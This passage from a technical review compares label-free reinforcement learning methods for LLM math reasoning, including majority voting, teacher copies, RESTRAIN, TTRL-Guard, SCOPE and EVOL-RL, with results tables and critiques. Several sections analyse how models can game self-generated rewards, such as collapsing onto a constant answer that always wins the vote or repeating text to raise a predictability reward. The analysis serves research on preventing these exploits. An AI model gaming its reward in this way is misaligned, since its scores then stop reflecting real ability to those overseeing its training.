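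Version III combines the two ideas. The teacher answers both the original and the paraphrase, and its majority answer to each becomes the label for the student's answers to the other.

| | Version I | Version II | Version III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels come from | Student, other wording | Teacher, same wording | Teacher, other wording |
| Student rollouts per problem | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| Teacher rollouts per problem | none | 8 | 16 |
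| KL weight | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

All three use the same batch size and learning rate as the majority-vote runs, with a sampling temperature of 1.0 and a limit of 3,072 tokens per response. Runs lasted 170 to 220 steps on MATH, 300 to 330 on DAPO and 100 to 130 on Open-RS. The teacher replaces GRPO's reference model, so it needs no extra memory, but the KL penalty then apparently ties the student to a moving teacher instead of the starting model.

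### Scores on GSM8K and AMC

These are the scores, in percent, for the three models that Zhang and colleagues trained with every version:

| Starting model | Trained on | Test | Majority vote | I | II | III | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | DAPO | GSM8K | 91.66 | 88.02 | 94.01 | 92.27 | 87.19 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | DAPO | AMC | 50.00 | 51.20 | 54.37 | 53.77 | 61.75 |
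| Qwen3-4B-Base | DAPO | GSM8K | 64.06 | 75.89 | 91.89 | 90.45 | 85.14 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | DAPO | AMC | 40.81 | 43.83 | 48.49 | 48.95 | 52.86 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | DAPO | GSM8K | 70.96 | 70.58 | 78.62 | 76.95 | 78.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | DAPO | AMC | 17.62 | 20.93 | 19.73 | 21.84 | 25.90 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | MATH | GSM8K | 89.76 | 93.70 | 92.42 | 90.98 | 87.26 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | MATH | AMC | 49.09 | 51.20 | 53.46 | 54.07 | 54.22 |
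| Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH | GSM8K | 90.07 | 91.28 | 88.86 | 90.75 | 89.76 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH | AMC | 45.33 | 46.08 | 45.93 | 48.80 | 51.20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH | GSM8K | 78.77 | 79.45 | 79.30 | 79.91 | 77.94 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH | AMC | 20.48 | 23.80 | 22.59 | 25.45 | 22.14 |

Version I's scores on DAPO presumably come from checkpoints saved before it collapsed.

Version II beat voting in eight of the eleven combinations of model and training set on GSM8K, and in eight on AMC. Its largest gain over voting was 27.8 points on GSM8K, for Qwen3-4B-Base trained on DAPO, where voting did worst. When the same model was trained on MATH, it scored 1.2 points lower with the teacher than with voting. The teacher therefore seems to help mainly by preventing an early collapse. On AMC, ground-truth training beat version II in ten of the eleven combinations.

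Version III beat version II in five of the table's six AMC comparisons but in only two of the six GSM8K comparisons. All the AMC gains were under three points, so the evidence hardly justifies generating twice as many rollouts.

The slow teacher also seems to narrow the model's answers less. When Qwen3-8B-Base trained on the AMC problems themselves, version II reached a lower average accuracy than voting (49.28% against 51.36%), but the model solved 76 of the 83 problems at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 71 after voting and 72 before training. With version I, average accuracy was higher (53.58%), but the model solved only 70 problems. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern.

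### What updating the teacher adds

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the teacher needs to change by freezing it at the starting model. For Qwen3-8B-Base trained on DAPO, freezing it lowered the GSM8K score from 94.01% to 88.40% and the AMC score from 54.37% to 51.66%. Updating the teacher also gave higher scores on both tests in the other three comparisons, although by less than half a point for Llama trained on MATH.

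The label-accuracy curves fit these scores. On DAPO, label accuracy rose steadily with the updated teacher and stayed nearly flat with the frozen one (around 25% for Qwen3-4B-Base). Under ordinary voting, it rose briefly and then fell to nearly zero. A frozen teacher is almost the same as a fixed list of labels, except that it votes again each time. Such labels look good beside a live vote that collapses, as in Shafayat's comparison, but worse beside a teacher that improves.

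### Does a slow copy prevent collapse or only delay it?

Because the teacher follows the student, a lasting change in the student eventually reaches the labels. At a constant update weight $\alpha$, the teacher's old weights lose half their influence in $\ln 2/(-\ln\alpha)$ steps. This half-life is about 69 steps when $\alpha$ is 0.99 and about 6,900 when it is 0.9999. The longest runs of Zhang and colleagues lasted 330 steps, which is nearly five half-lives at 0.99 but about 5% of one at 0.9999.

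Adding up the contributions over a 300-step run with their schedule shows where the final teacher comes from:

| Source of the teacher's final weights | Share |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 22% |
| Student during steps 1–150 | 53% |
| Student during steps 151–300 | 25% |

The last 75 steps contribute only about 4% of the teacher's weights, though this share is only a rough guide to their effect on its votes. If the student started to go wrong at step 225, the labels would hardly change before the run ended. A run of this length would therefore likely stay stable even if the teacher only delays collapse.

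A longer run with the same nominal settings would be a different experiment, because the cosine curve stretches to match the run's length. In a 3,000-step run, the teacher's half-life would stay below 100 steps for about the first 1,100 steps, and the starting model would contribute less than a millionth of the teacher's final weights.

The best direct evidence for delay comes from computer vision. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) studied image classifiers that adapt to a stream of corrupted images without labels. In one experiment, the student learned to agree with a teacher whose update weight was 0.999. After one pass through the images, average accuracy was 27.3% with this teacher and 28.8% with a frozen one, so updating seemed nearly harmless. When the stream repeated 20 times, average accuracy was 7.9% with the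 updated teacher and 31.3% with the frozen one, while the original model scored 18.0% without adaptation. In another experiment, a teacher with a weight of 0.9999 beat the frozen one over 20 repetitions but fell well below it over 100.

These experiments updated the teacher by the same rule, although they tested image classification rather than mathematical reasoning and used neither votes nor reinforcement learning. The reason for concern is also the same. After $n$ steps at a constant weight $\alpha$, the starting model's share of the teacher is $\alpha^n$, which shrinks towards zero while the student's errors keep entering the average.

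A rough calculation shows how long a delay could last. Let $s$ be the student's lean towards one constant answer and $\tau$ the teacher's. Suppose that the teacher's labels push the student further in the same direction, and that the teacher follows at the rate $\kappa = 1-\alpha$:

$$\frac{ds}{dk} = g\,\tau, \qquad \frac{d\tau}{dk} = \kappa\,(s-\tau)$$

Under live voting, $\tau = s$ and the lean grows at the rate $g$. With a slow teacher, it eventually grows at the rate

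$$\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(-\kappa + \sqrt{\kappa^2 + 4g\kappa}\right)$$

This is smaller than $g$ but positive whenever the teacher moves at all. If the lean grows by 5% per step under live voting (an assumed figure), the result is:

| Labels from | Half-life (steps) | Starting model's share after 300 steps | Steps for the lean to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live vote | – | 0% | 14 |
| Teacher, weight 0.99 | 69 | 5% | 39 |
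| Teacher, weight 0.999 | 693 | 74% | 105 |
| Teacher, weight 0.9999 | 6,931 | 97% | 317 |
| Frozen teacher | unlimited | 100% | No exponential growth |

If live voting collapsed at step 150, a teacher with a constant weight of 0.99 would collapse at around step 420, and one with 0.999 at around step 1,100. A run of 300 steps, twice as long as voting took to collapse, is a reasonable minimum for testing other remedies, but it would end before either teacher collapsed.

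Delaying collapse could still prevent it. In Ding's theory, a shared drift grows only until the model has settled on an answer to each problem. A slow teacher holds back the drift without weakening each label's effect on the student, so the student might settle on its answers before the drift causes collapse. This is more likely with a small training set.

A useful test would hold the weight constant at 0.99 in one run and 0.999 in another, and compare both with a frozen teacher and live voting. If live voting collapsed at around step 150, the runs should last at least 1,500 steps. If collapse came later with the heavier weight, that would suggest the teacher only delays it. If runs at 0.99 with several random seeds lasted ten times as long as live voting without collapsing, that would be good evidence that the teacher prevents collapse.

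### Remembering past labels

Labels can also draw on earlier stages of training without a second copy of the model. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to judge which of two responses is better. It codes a preference for one response as +1 and for the other as −1, then adds the average of the current votes to the average of all past labels for the same pair. The sign of the sum is the new label. If the current votes average −0.2 and the past labels average 0.5, the sum is 0.3 and the label is +1.

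This makes labels very stable, perhaps too stable. If every past label for a pair is +1, even a unanimous vote for the other response brings the sum only to zero. That removes the reward for the pair but doesn't reverse the label, so an early mistake is almost as hard to correct as it is under fixed labels.

The method averaged 70.3% across five tests of judging with Qwen3-4B and 72.2% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 69.5% and 71.7% for ordinary voting. Training lasted only four passes, so each pair had few past labels, and the comparison provides little evidence about long runs.

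### Votes from several models

Other models can supply labels without descending from the student at all. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd*, trained four models from different developers together: Qwen2.5-7B, GLM-4-9B, InternLM3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They call the method RLCCF. Each model samples 16 responses per problem, and all 64 count towards a shared label:

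$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{n=1}^{4} SC_n \cdot (\text{number of model } n\text{'s responses that answer } a)$$

The weight $SC_n$ is the share of model $n$'s responses that give its most common answer. Each model then trains on its own 16 responses, and each response that matches the shared label gets a reward of 1.

Training made three passes over 700 MATH problems, or about 260 steps. The table shows average accuracy on MATH-500, AMC, AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench. The unweighted version counts all 64 responses equally.

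| Model | Before training | Own votes | Shared votes, unweighted | Shared votes, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.92 | 40.31 | 39.74 | 40.60 |
| GLM-4-9B | 32.99 | 36.96 | 37.44 | 38.48 |
| InternLM3-8B-Instruct | 34.51 | 39.65 | 39.54 | 39.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.68 | 24.00 | 25.09 | 25.51 |

The weighted method beat self-voting for every model, though mostly by a small margin. Sharing votes without weights raised the four-model average only 0.2 points above self-voting, and adding the weights raised it by about another 0.65. GLM and Llama, which gained the least from self-voting, gained the most from the group's votes.

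The benefit was clearer for the group as a whole. Sharing raised the accuracy of the four models' combined majority vote from 48.70% before training to 50.90%, while training each model on its own votes lowered it to 48.06%. Sharing also reduces sampling if you want to train all four models, because the group needs 64 responses per problem in total instead of 64 per model.

The weights also add a risk that one confident but wrong model will outvote several hesitant models that are right. A model contributes $16 \times SC_n^2$ to its favourite answer. Suppose one model gives the wrong answer 15 in 14 of its 16 responses, while each of the other three gives the right answer 12 in five and scatters the rest. If every response counts equally, answer 12 wins by 15 votes to 14, but with the weights, answer 15 wins by 12.25 to 4.69. Yuan and colleagues justify the weights by showing that self-consistency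 correlates strongly with accuracy within each model on MATH-500 (0.89 to 0.99). But training on votes makes a model more consistent whether or not it is right, so the model whose answers have become most concentrated could come to dominate the label.

They also argue that averaging over models cancels their biases, assuming the biases are independent and average to zero. This is more plausible when the models have different developers and training data, but they still learn from much of the same public text. When four models each favour a wrong answer on 30% of problems, at least three will be wrong on about 8% of problems if their failures are independent, and on 30% if they all fail on the same ones. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* predicts that self-generated labels will fail where errors are shared, as with common misconceptions.

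Training on a shared label makes the models less independent over time. In a case that Yuan and colleagues present as a success, the four models' answers converged on one peak. The group could in principle learn to give the same constant answer, as a single model can, although all four models would have to learn it. Yuan and colleagues did not see this in their runs, where shared labels stayed more accurate than labels from self-voting. But self-voting did not collapse in these runs either, so they don't show whether using a group prevents collapse.

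### Scoring by a separate frozen model

A frozen outside model doesn't follow the student at all. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, reward a response for being predictable to such a model, which they call the verifier. In its simplest form, the reward is the verifier's average log-probability for the response:

$$r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_{\text{verifier}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

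The main experiments scored each token separately and used a Gemma model of about four billion parameters as the verifier. This reward needs no final answer to vote on, so the training used open-ended instructions. Two AI judges then compared responses to 805 prompts. The trained models won 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons with their own starting models, counting each tie as half a win.

With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the student, the win rate depended on the verifier. It was 55.8% when the verifier had random weights, 63.0% when the student's own model was the verifier, and 70.0% with the best Gemma verifier. About two thirds of the best verifier's gain over an even 50% therefore required no outside model.

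Gorbett and Shirazi say that a model can't exploit this reward through self-consistency, which is true, but it could probably still raise the reward by repeating text, as models did under the entropy rewards. The mathematics also favours narrow output. The expected total log-probability under the verifier equals

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{student}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{verifier}}) - H(\pi_{\text{student}})$$

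so maximising it lowers the student's entropy $H$ as well as its distance from the verifier. Without a penalty, the best policy would always give the verifier's single most probable response.

They acknowledge that the student could drift towards the verifier's style or collapse towards the outputs the verifier scores highest. They saw neither, but they did not test long runs, and their students had only 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They also did not measure mathematical accuracy, so it is unknown whether this reward would keep working for longer than majority voting on GSM8K or AMC.

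## Weighting votes and protecting minority answers

Plain majority voting uses the most common answer as the label, whether three of eight rollouts agree on it or seven. Several remedies still use the current model's own vote but limit how much a doubtful vote can change the model.

### RESTRAIN

Yu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RESTRAIN*, use every answer in the group as a label, not just the winner. They compute the GRPO loss as if each answer in turn were correct, then add up the losses with these weights:

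$$w_j = \frac{g(f_j)}{\sum_{\ell} g(f_\ell)}, \qquad g(f) = \exp\left(-\frac{(f-1)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $f_j$ is the share of rollouts that give answer $j$, and $\sigma$ is 0.5. Frequent answers count most, but the runners-up still count.

Each problem also has a fixed weight, which is $g$ applied to the leading answer's share of the starting model's votes. The weight is 1 if those votes were unanimous and 0.32 if the leading answer got a quarter of them.

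The last part is a penalty for groups without consensus. If no answer gets at least 3 of 16 votes, every rollout receives a reward of 0 and an advantage of −1. Yu and colleagues want this to make the model explore alternatives, but its average effect is to make the model agree with itself. If $M$ is the number of votes for the leading answer and $y_i$ are the rollouts, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}[M<3]\sum_i \nabla\log\pi(y_i)\Big] = \nabla P(M<3)$$

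Penalising all the rollouts in only these groups therefore makes such groups less likely to be drawn again, ignoring GRPO's averaging over response length. The penalty favours consensus on any answer, right or wrong.

### TTRL-Guard

TTRL-Guard is the remedy that Lin and colleagues propose in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. It follows each problem's flip rate over its last five votes and does three things:

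1. **Scale the update.** Multiply the problem's loss by 1 minus half its flip rate. Reduce it by a further 30% if the current vote share is above 60% while the flip rate is above 30%, or by 15% if the answer has never been contested and its average share is above 60%.
2. **Reward strong minorities.** While the flip rate is above 30%, give a small reward to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes. This enters as a second loss, with a share of the total that rises with the flip rate to at most 30%.
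3. **Skip settled problems.** If a problem's flip rate has ever exceeded 30% and its average vote share is now above 50%, skip its update with a probability of 70%. Skip no more than a quarter of the problems at any step.

The scaling has to apply to the loss, because GRPO's normalization would cancel it if it were applied to the reward. Multiplying every reward in a group by 0.8 also multiplies their spread by 0.8, so the advantages don't change.

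The formula reduces updates most when the flip rate is high, which is odd because the Llama model's votes were right far more often then than afterwards. The abstract describes the opposite, with updates getting smaller as the flip rate declines. Slower updates may still help by averaging out sampling noise, but averaging favours whichever answer is already ahead.

### A group split 4-3-1

Suppose four of eight rollouts give the wrong answer 15, three give the right answer 12, and one gives 7, which is also wrong. Plain voting gives a reward of 1 to each rollout that answered 15 and 0 to the others.

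RESTRAIN gives the three answers weights of 0.47, 0.36 and 0.17. For TTRL-Guard, suppose that the majority changed in two of the last five votes and that the average vote share is below 50%, so that the update goes ahead. The answer 12 has enough votes for the minority reward, which makes up 12% of the loss, and the whole loss is multiplied by 0.8. The resulting advantages are:

| Answer | Rollouts | Plain vote | RESTRAIN | TTRL-Guard | Ground truth |
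|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (wrong) | 4 | +1.00 | +0.13 | +0.63 | −0.77 |
| 12 (right) | 3 | −1.00 | −0.08 | −0.58 | +1.29 |
| 7 (wrong) | 1 | −1.00 | −0.30 | −0.78 | −0.77 |

(RESTRAIN's problem weight would shrink its column further, to about 60% of these values if the starting model's leading answer also had half the votes.)

RESTRAIN nearly cancels the update and TTRL-Guard weakens it by about 40%, but neither makes the right answer more probable. Both mainly slow the shift toward the wrong answer, and in the meantime updates from other problems may make 12 the most common answer.

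The same calculation shows why the weights matter so much in RESTRAIN. If all three answers had equal weights, the lone 7 would get an advantage of +0.29 and the other two answers would get slightly negative advantages, because GRPO gives rare successes large advantages. Yu and colleagues found that equal weights made training collapse even sooner than using only the majority answer.

### How long RESTRAIN lasts

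Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14,000 DAPO problems, with 16 rollouts per problem:

| Labels | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2025 | MMLU-STEM | Six-test average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.0 | 45.6 | 7.9 | 58.3 | 38.0 |
| Majority vote | 76.3 | 52.6 | 8.3 | 59.4 | 42.2 |
| Vote held once, before training | 76.9 | 51.8 | 12.0 | 59.4 | 43.1 |
| RESTRAIN | 83.0 | 60.2 | 17.9 | 80.9 | 51.0 |
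| Ground truth | 85.0 | 69.3 | 20.8 | 73.7 | 51.4 |

(The average leaves out AMC and includes three tests not shown.)

RESTRAIN did worse than training on correct answers on every mathematics test, including by nine points on AMC. Its average was almost as high because it did better on two science tests, especially MMLU-STEM. It still beat plain voting by a large margin, and it also beat voting on the other models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (20.6% against 19.3% on average over five mathematics tests).

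RESTRAIN's stability is more impressive. Plain voting collapsed after about 50 steps, while RESTRAIN was still improving at about 1,600, far beyond the minimum of twice the baseline's lifetime. Without the fixed problem weights, accuracy fell sharply after about 1,500 steps. The full method ran only about 100 steps past that point, which is too few to tell whether the weights prevent a late collapse or only delay it. When Yu and colleagues recalculated the weights from the current model during training, the run collapsed at around 100 steps, so at least part of RESTRAIN's stability comes from a signal that the model cannot change.

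The method is also very sensitive to its settings:

| Setting | Lower value | Chosen value | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the weighting, σ | 0.25: 42.2 | 0.5: 51.0 | 1: 37.0 |
| Penalty without consensus | 0.1: 44.0 | 1: 51.0 | 2: 39.1 |
| Votes needed to avoid the penalty | 2: 42.5 | 3: 51.0 | 5: 43.0 |

(Each entry gives the setting, then the six-test average in percent.)

A small change to any of these values removes most or all of the lead over plain voting. They can't be tuned without labelled problems, although Yu and colleagues used the same ones for every model and problem set. Removing the penalty lowered the average to 42.1%, and skipping the groups without consensus gave 41.7%, so the gain comes from pushing the model towards agreement, not from filtering out bad votes.

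In the tuning results, the scores for a threshold of eight votes match those for the version without answer weights on all six tests, so at least one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

### What TTRL-Guard protects

Lin and colleagues trained separately on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500, using the test problems themselves. They sampled 64 responses per problem for the vote, made 30 or 60 passes, and averaged five runs. They also tested SCOPE, a method from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, that weights each vote by the model's confidence. The average pass@1 over the four tests was:

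| Starting model | Before training | Majority vote | SCOPE | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.3 | 24.1 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.3 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3 | 57.6 | 59.5 | 59.7 |

TTRL-Guard beat plain voting on all three models, but about two thirds of its gain on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct came from AIME 2025, where an 8.5-point gain amounts to two or three problems. Each of its three parts also helped when used alone. On Qwen3-4B, the minority reward by itself averaged 59.5%, almost as much as the full method.

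The main purpose was to prevent accuracy from falling on individual problems. On MATH-500, the share of problems on which the Llama model got worse fell from 60.2% to 28.0%, counting moderate declines from middling accuracy. Under the stricter definition of a degraded problem, it fell from 53.8% to 24.0%.

Like the losses it is meant to repair, that improvement is hard to reconcile with the test scores. Lin and colleagues report that accuracy on degraded problems fell by an average of 63 points under voting and 75 under TTRL-Guard. Given those declines, protecting so many problems should have raised MATH-500 accuracy by about 16 points, but it rose by only 5.2, from 52.1% to 57.3%. The method probably protects some problems, but its effect is less certain than the drop from 60.2% to 28.0% suggests.

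Plain voting did not collapse in these runs, so they don't show whether TTRL-Guard prevents collapse. TTRL-Guard also cannot work in a single pass, and filling its five-vote history takes about a fifth of a 30-pass run. Lin and colleagues recommend the method for models that initially succeed on about 30% to 70% of attempts. Skipping updates made each step 29% faster on the 7B model, while the extra bookkeeping made each step 4% slower on the Llama model.

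### Confidence, a second vote and intermediate steps

SCOPE weights each response's vote by the model's confidence in its reasoning, so an answer with fewer responses can win. It splits each response into steps, averages the token confidence within each step, and then averages across the steps. In the 4-3-1 group, 12 would win only if the model's average confidence in the responses for 12 were more than a third higher than in those for 15.

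SCOPE also divides the rollouts into subgroups and labels each one by a vote on its own random resample of all the responses. If every response in the 4-3-1 group were equally confident, 12 would lead in about 28% of resamples of eight. In those cases, some of the right answers would earn a reward even though 15 leads overall.

Wang and colleagues report average gains over plain voting of 1.8 to 4.4 points on four models, across the same four tests. On MATH-500, though, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did slightly worse than with plain voting (61.67% against 62.93%). Lin and colleagues found no gain on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in their comparison. Together, these results suggest that confidence is a useful guide for only some models.

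Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, hold a second vote with a temporarily altered copy of the model. After the first vote, they take one training step on the copy that makes its most confident tokens less probable, then sample again. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are an answer's shares in the two votes, the label is the answer with the largest harmonic mean:

$$\frac{2\,p_0\,p_1}{p_0+p_1}$$

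An answer therefore has to do reasonably well in both votes. Suppose the second vote in the example is two for 15, five for 12 and one for 7. Then 12 scores 0.47 and 15 scores 0.33, so 12 becomes the label. Rollouts that give 12 get a reward of 1, those that give 15, the original majority answer, get 0.5, and the rest get 0. Du and colleagues chose 0.5 to keep the original majority answer from getting a negative advantage, but here it still gets −0.38, compared with +1.13 for 12, the right answer.

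They made two passes through the DAPO problems:

| Starting model | GSM8K, vote → dual | AMC, vote → dual | Eight-test average, vote → dual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 71.8 → 79.1 | 21.5 → 23.3 | 27.8 → 31.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 91.3 → 91.7 | 44.7 → 45.6 | 46.4 → 47.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 92.9 → 93.3 | 51.2 → 51.9 | 50.2 → 50.9 |

The benefit was clear only on the Llama model, whose GSM8K score voting had lowered from 76.1% before training. The Qwen models gained about one point, which is small for twice as many rollouts.

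CoVo, introduced in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), measures the consistency and volatility of the reasoning that leads to an answer. After each reasoning step, the model computes how probable each candidate answer would be if the response ended there. Consistency is the share of steps at which the response's own final answer is the most probable candidate. Volatility is how late in the response a different candidate was last the most probable. Correct responses tended to have higher consistency and lower volatility.

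The reward represents each response as a vector whose length is its consistency and whose angle is its volatility, then averages the vectors of responses with the same answer and takes the length of the result. Because a vector's length does not depend on its angle, volatility has no effect on the reward if only one response gives that answer. If several do, the reward penalises differences in their volatility rather than volatility itself. A model whose answer is fixed at 0 before it starts reasoning would also have perfect consistency, so the method has to rely on a separate bonus for less predictable reasoning to guard against this constant-answer exploit.

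CoVo's gains over plain voting were tiny. On GSM8K, it scored 79.6% against 79.5% with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 88.7% against 88.6% with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. On AMC, the two methods tied with the Llama model and differed by one problem out of 40 with the Qwen model.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, ICML 2026), which shares its main title with the SCOPE paper, relies even less on the number of votes. Its method, self-reflective test-time reinforcement learning, picks one response for each distinct answer, summarises it, and asks the model to choose the most plausible. In the 4-3-1 group, 15, 12 and 7 would each have one candidate. This raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 29.1% to 55.8%, 9.1 points more than plain voting. The label now depends on whether the model can recognise a right answer even when it seldom produces it.

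### Votes from few rollouts

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* shows that, with two possible answers and $m$ rollouts, the chance that the sampled majority differs from the model's most probable answer is at most $e^{-2m\gamma^2}$, where $\gamma$ is how far that answer's probability exceeds one half. Adding rollouts therefore quickly makes the vote more reliable, but only on problems where the most probable answer is right.

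The accompanying method, PC-Dr.DPO, trains on pairs of responses, one with the chosen answer and one without it. When the vote is close, it gives more weight to pairs that the updated model already ranks in the intended order, which should keep the update small. But the model that generated the rollouts is also the reference for this ranking, so at the first update of each step every pair has the same score and gets the same weight, however close the vote was. The weighting can matter only in later updates, after the model has changed.

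PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best of three other methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test, with 18 wins, four ties and two cases in which every method collapsed. The scores come from the final checkpoint, not the best one. After roughly 3,400 steps, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score on 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro fell from 39.5% to 10.9% with plain voting but rose to 45.3% with PC-Dr.DPO.

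It is unclear which part of the method made the difference, because PC-Dr.DPO also replaces GRPO and stores the responses to any problem on which all the rollouts agree. If the majority answer later changes, the method trains the model on the stored responses again. On MATH-500, this memory raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy from 56.3% to 58.4%, but it would protect a unanimous wrong answer in the same way.

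### When the model is confidently wrong

Most of these methods assume that a large or stable majority is more likely to be right, which is true on average. Yu and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer on the DAPO problems was right more often when it had more votes, and this still held after 510 steps of training with their answer and problem weights.

Even if larger majorities are more often right on average, that does not help on a problem where nearly all rollouts give the same wrong answer. Suppose seven rollouts give 15 and one gives the right answer, 12. Plain voting gives 12 an advantage of −2.65. RESTRAIN gives it −1.68, a much larger penalty than the −0.08 in the close vote, because it weights large majorities as reliable. TTRL-Guard gives it about −2.25 if 15 has always led, since a single vote is too few for the minority reward. If the answers had competed earlier,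 TTRL-Guard would usually skip the update, which leaves the error in place.

Under the other methods, 12 could win only in extreme cases. Under SCOPE, the lone response would have to be more than seven times as confident as the average of the others. Under Dual Consensus, even a second vote of seven to one for 12 would only produce a tie. If all eight rollouts give 15, reweighting the votes cannot make 12 win, because no rollout voted for it.

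As Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on the 30 AIME 2025 problems, the average vote share rose towards 100% while label accuracy stayed close to zero, and test accuracy eventually fell to zero. PC-Dr.DPO also collapsed with this model and dataset. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels* concludes that such errors generally cannot be identified without outside supervision, because a confident majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

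Vote share is an even poorer guide when a problem has several right answers. In *MS-TTRL*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on puzzles in which several three-dimensional structures fit the same evidence. After majority-vote training, the model had settled on one answer per puzzle, so it found on average only 9.07% of each puzzle's valid structures, with no variation across five random seeds. When the model instead checked each candidate against the rules, and training gave rare accepted answers more weight, it found 57.13%.

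Checks of a starting model's accuracy at different levels of agreement should therefore focus most on majorities of 90% or more. If many of these majorities are wrong, reweighting the votes will do little to correct them, even if it works well when the vote is close.

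## Rewarding variety among answers

Other methods reward variety to keep the right answer from disappearing from the rollouts. The simplest use an entropy bonus, the opposite of a certainty reward. Others reward unusual reasoning or rare final answers.

### Novel reasoning

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, propose EVOL-RL, in which the vote decides which rollouts to favour and novelty decides by how much. A separate model turns the reasoning in each rollout into a vector, so that similar reasoning gives similar vectors. The novelty of rollout $i$ is

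$$u_i = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar s_i + m_i)$$

where $\bar s_i$ is its average similarity to the other rollouts on the same side of the vote and $m_i$ is its similarity to the closest match in the whole group. EVOL-RL rescales novelty to run from 0 to 1 on each side of the vote, which gives $\tilde u_i$, and then sets the reward:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 0.5 + 0.5\,\tilde u_i & \text{majority answer} \\ -1 + 0.5\,\tilde u_i & \text{any other answer} \\ -1 & \text{no readable answer} \end{cases}$$

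A majority answer therefore always gets a higher reward than a minority one. The method also adds a small entropy bonus and raises GRPO's upper clipping limit, which lets rare tokens with a high advantage gain more probability before clipping limits the increase.

These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base, as pass@1 / pass@16 in percent:

| Trained on | Test | Before training | Majority vote | EVOL-RL |
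|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | AIME 2024 | 10.0 / 32.4 | 12.1 / 23.2 | 20.7 / 47.6 |
| MATH | AIME 2025 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 6.8 / 28.6 | 17.5 / 39.9 |
| MATH | AMC | 39.3 / 75.2 | 42.5 / 75.2 | 51.4 / 80.3 |
| AIME 2024 | AIME 2024 | 10.0 / 32.4 | 16.7 / 16.7 | 20.6 / 40.9 |
| AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 4.6 / 18.5 | 17.1 / 42.0 |

The score of 16.7 / 16.7 means complete lock-in. After training by majority vote on the 30 AIME 2024 problems, the model solved five every time and the other 25 never, although it could originally solve about ten within 16 attempts. EVOL-RL beat voting by an average of 5.3 points on pass@1 and 11.8 on pass@16 across two model sizes, three training sets and five tests.

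Much of this gain may depend little on voting. When Zhou and colleagues added the same three components to training on correct answers, AIME 2024 scores rose by 8.5 points on pass@1 and 12.7 on pass@16. The model also learned to reason at greater length. In the MATH-500 run, its average response grew from 593 to 1,983 tokens between steps 40 and 105, while under plain voting it shrank from 524 to 488.

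Removing the novelty reward from that run lowered pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 43.2% to 27.0%, about the level of plain voting. The effect of the entropy bonus is harder to judge. Without it, a model trained on AIME 2024 scored within about two points of the untrained model on every measure, so it seems to have learned almost nothing. But removing both the entropy bonus and the higher clipping limit restored most of the pass@1 gains, which is odd if the entropy bonus is essential.

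The novelty reward protects different ways of reaching an answer more than different answers. If seven rollouts give 15 and one gives 12, the 12 is the only minority answer, so its rescaled novelty is 0 and its reward is −1, the lowest possible. Its advantage is about −2.55, only slightly better than the −2.65 under plain voting.

EVOL-RL did preserve right answers in the minority, though. Among MATH-500 problems where the majority answer was wrong, the share with at least one right response stayed at about 50% over 180 steps of EVOL-RL, but fell from 46.6% to 34.4% under voting. The entropy bonus may explain the difference, or varied reasoning may lead to more varied answers.

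EVOL-RL also does not prevent the constant-answer exploit. A model that wrote different nonsense each time and always ended with 0 would win every vote and score well on novelty. Zhou and colleagues did not see this, but they trained for 180 steps of eight problems each, which is fewer than three passes through MATH-500, and training with plain voting did not collapse in that time either.

### Rare answers

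Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, propose DARE, which gives every answer a graded reward and adds a bonus for rare answers:

$$r = \hat p + \alpha\Big(1 - \frac{n}{M}\Big)(1-u)$$

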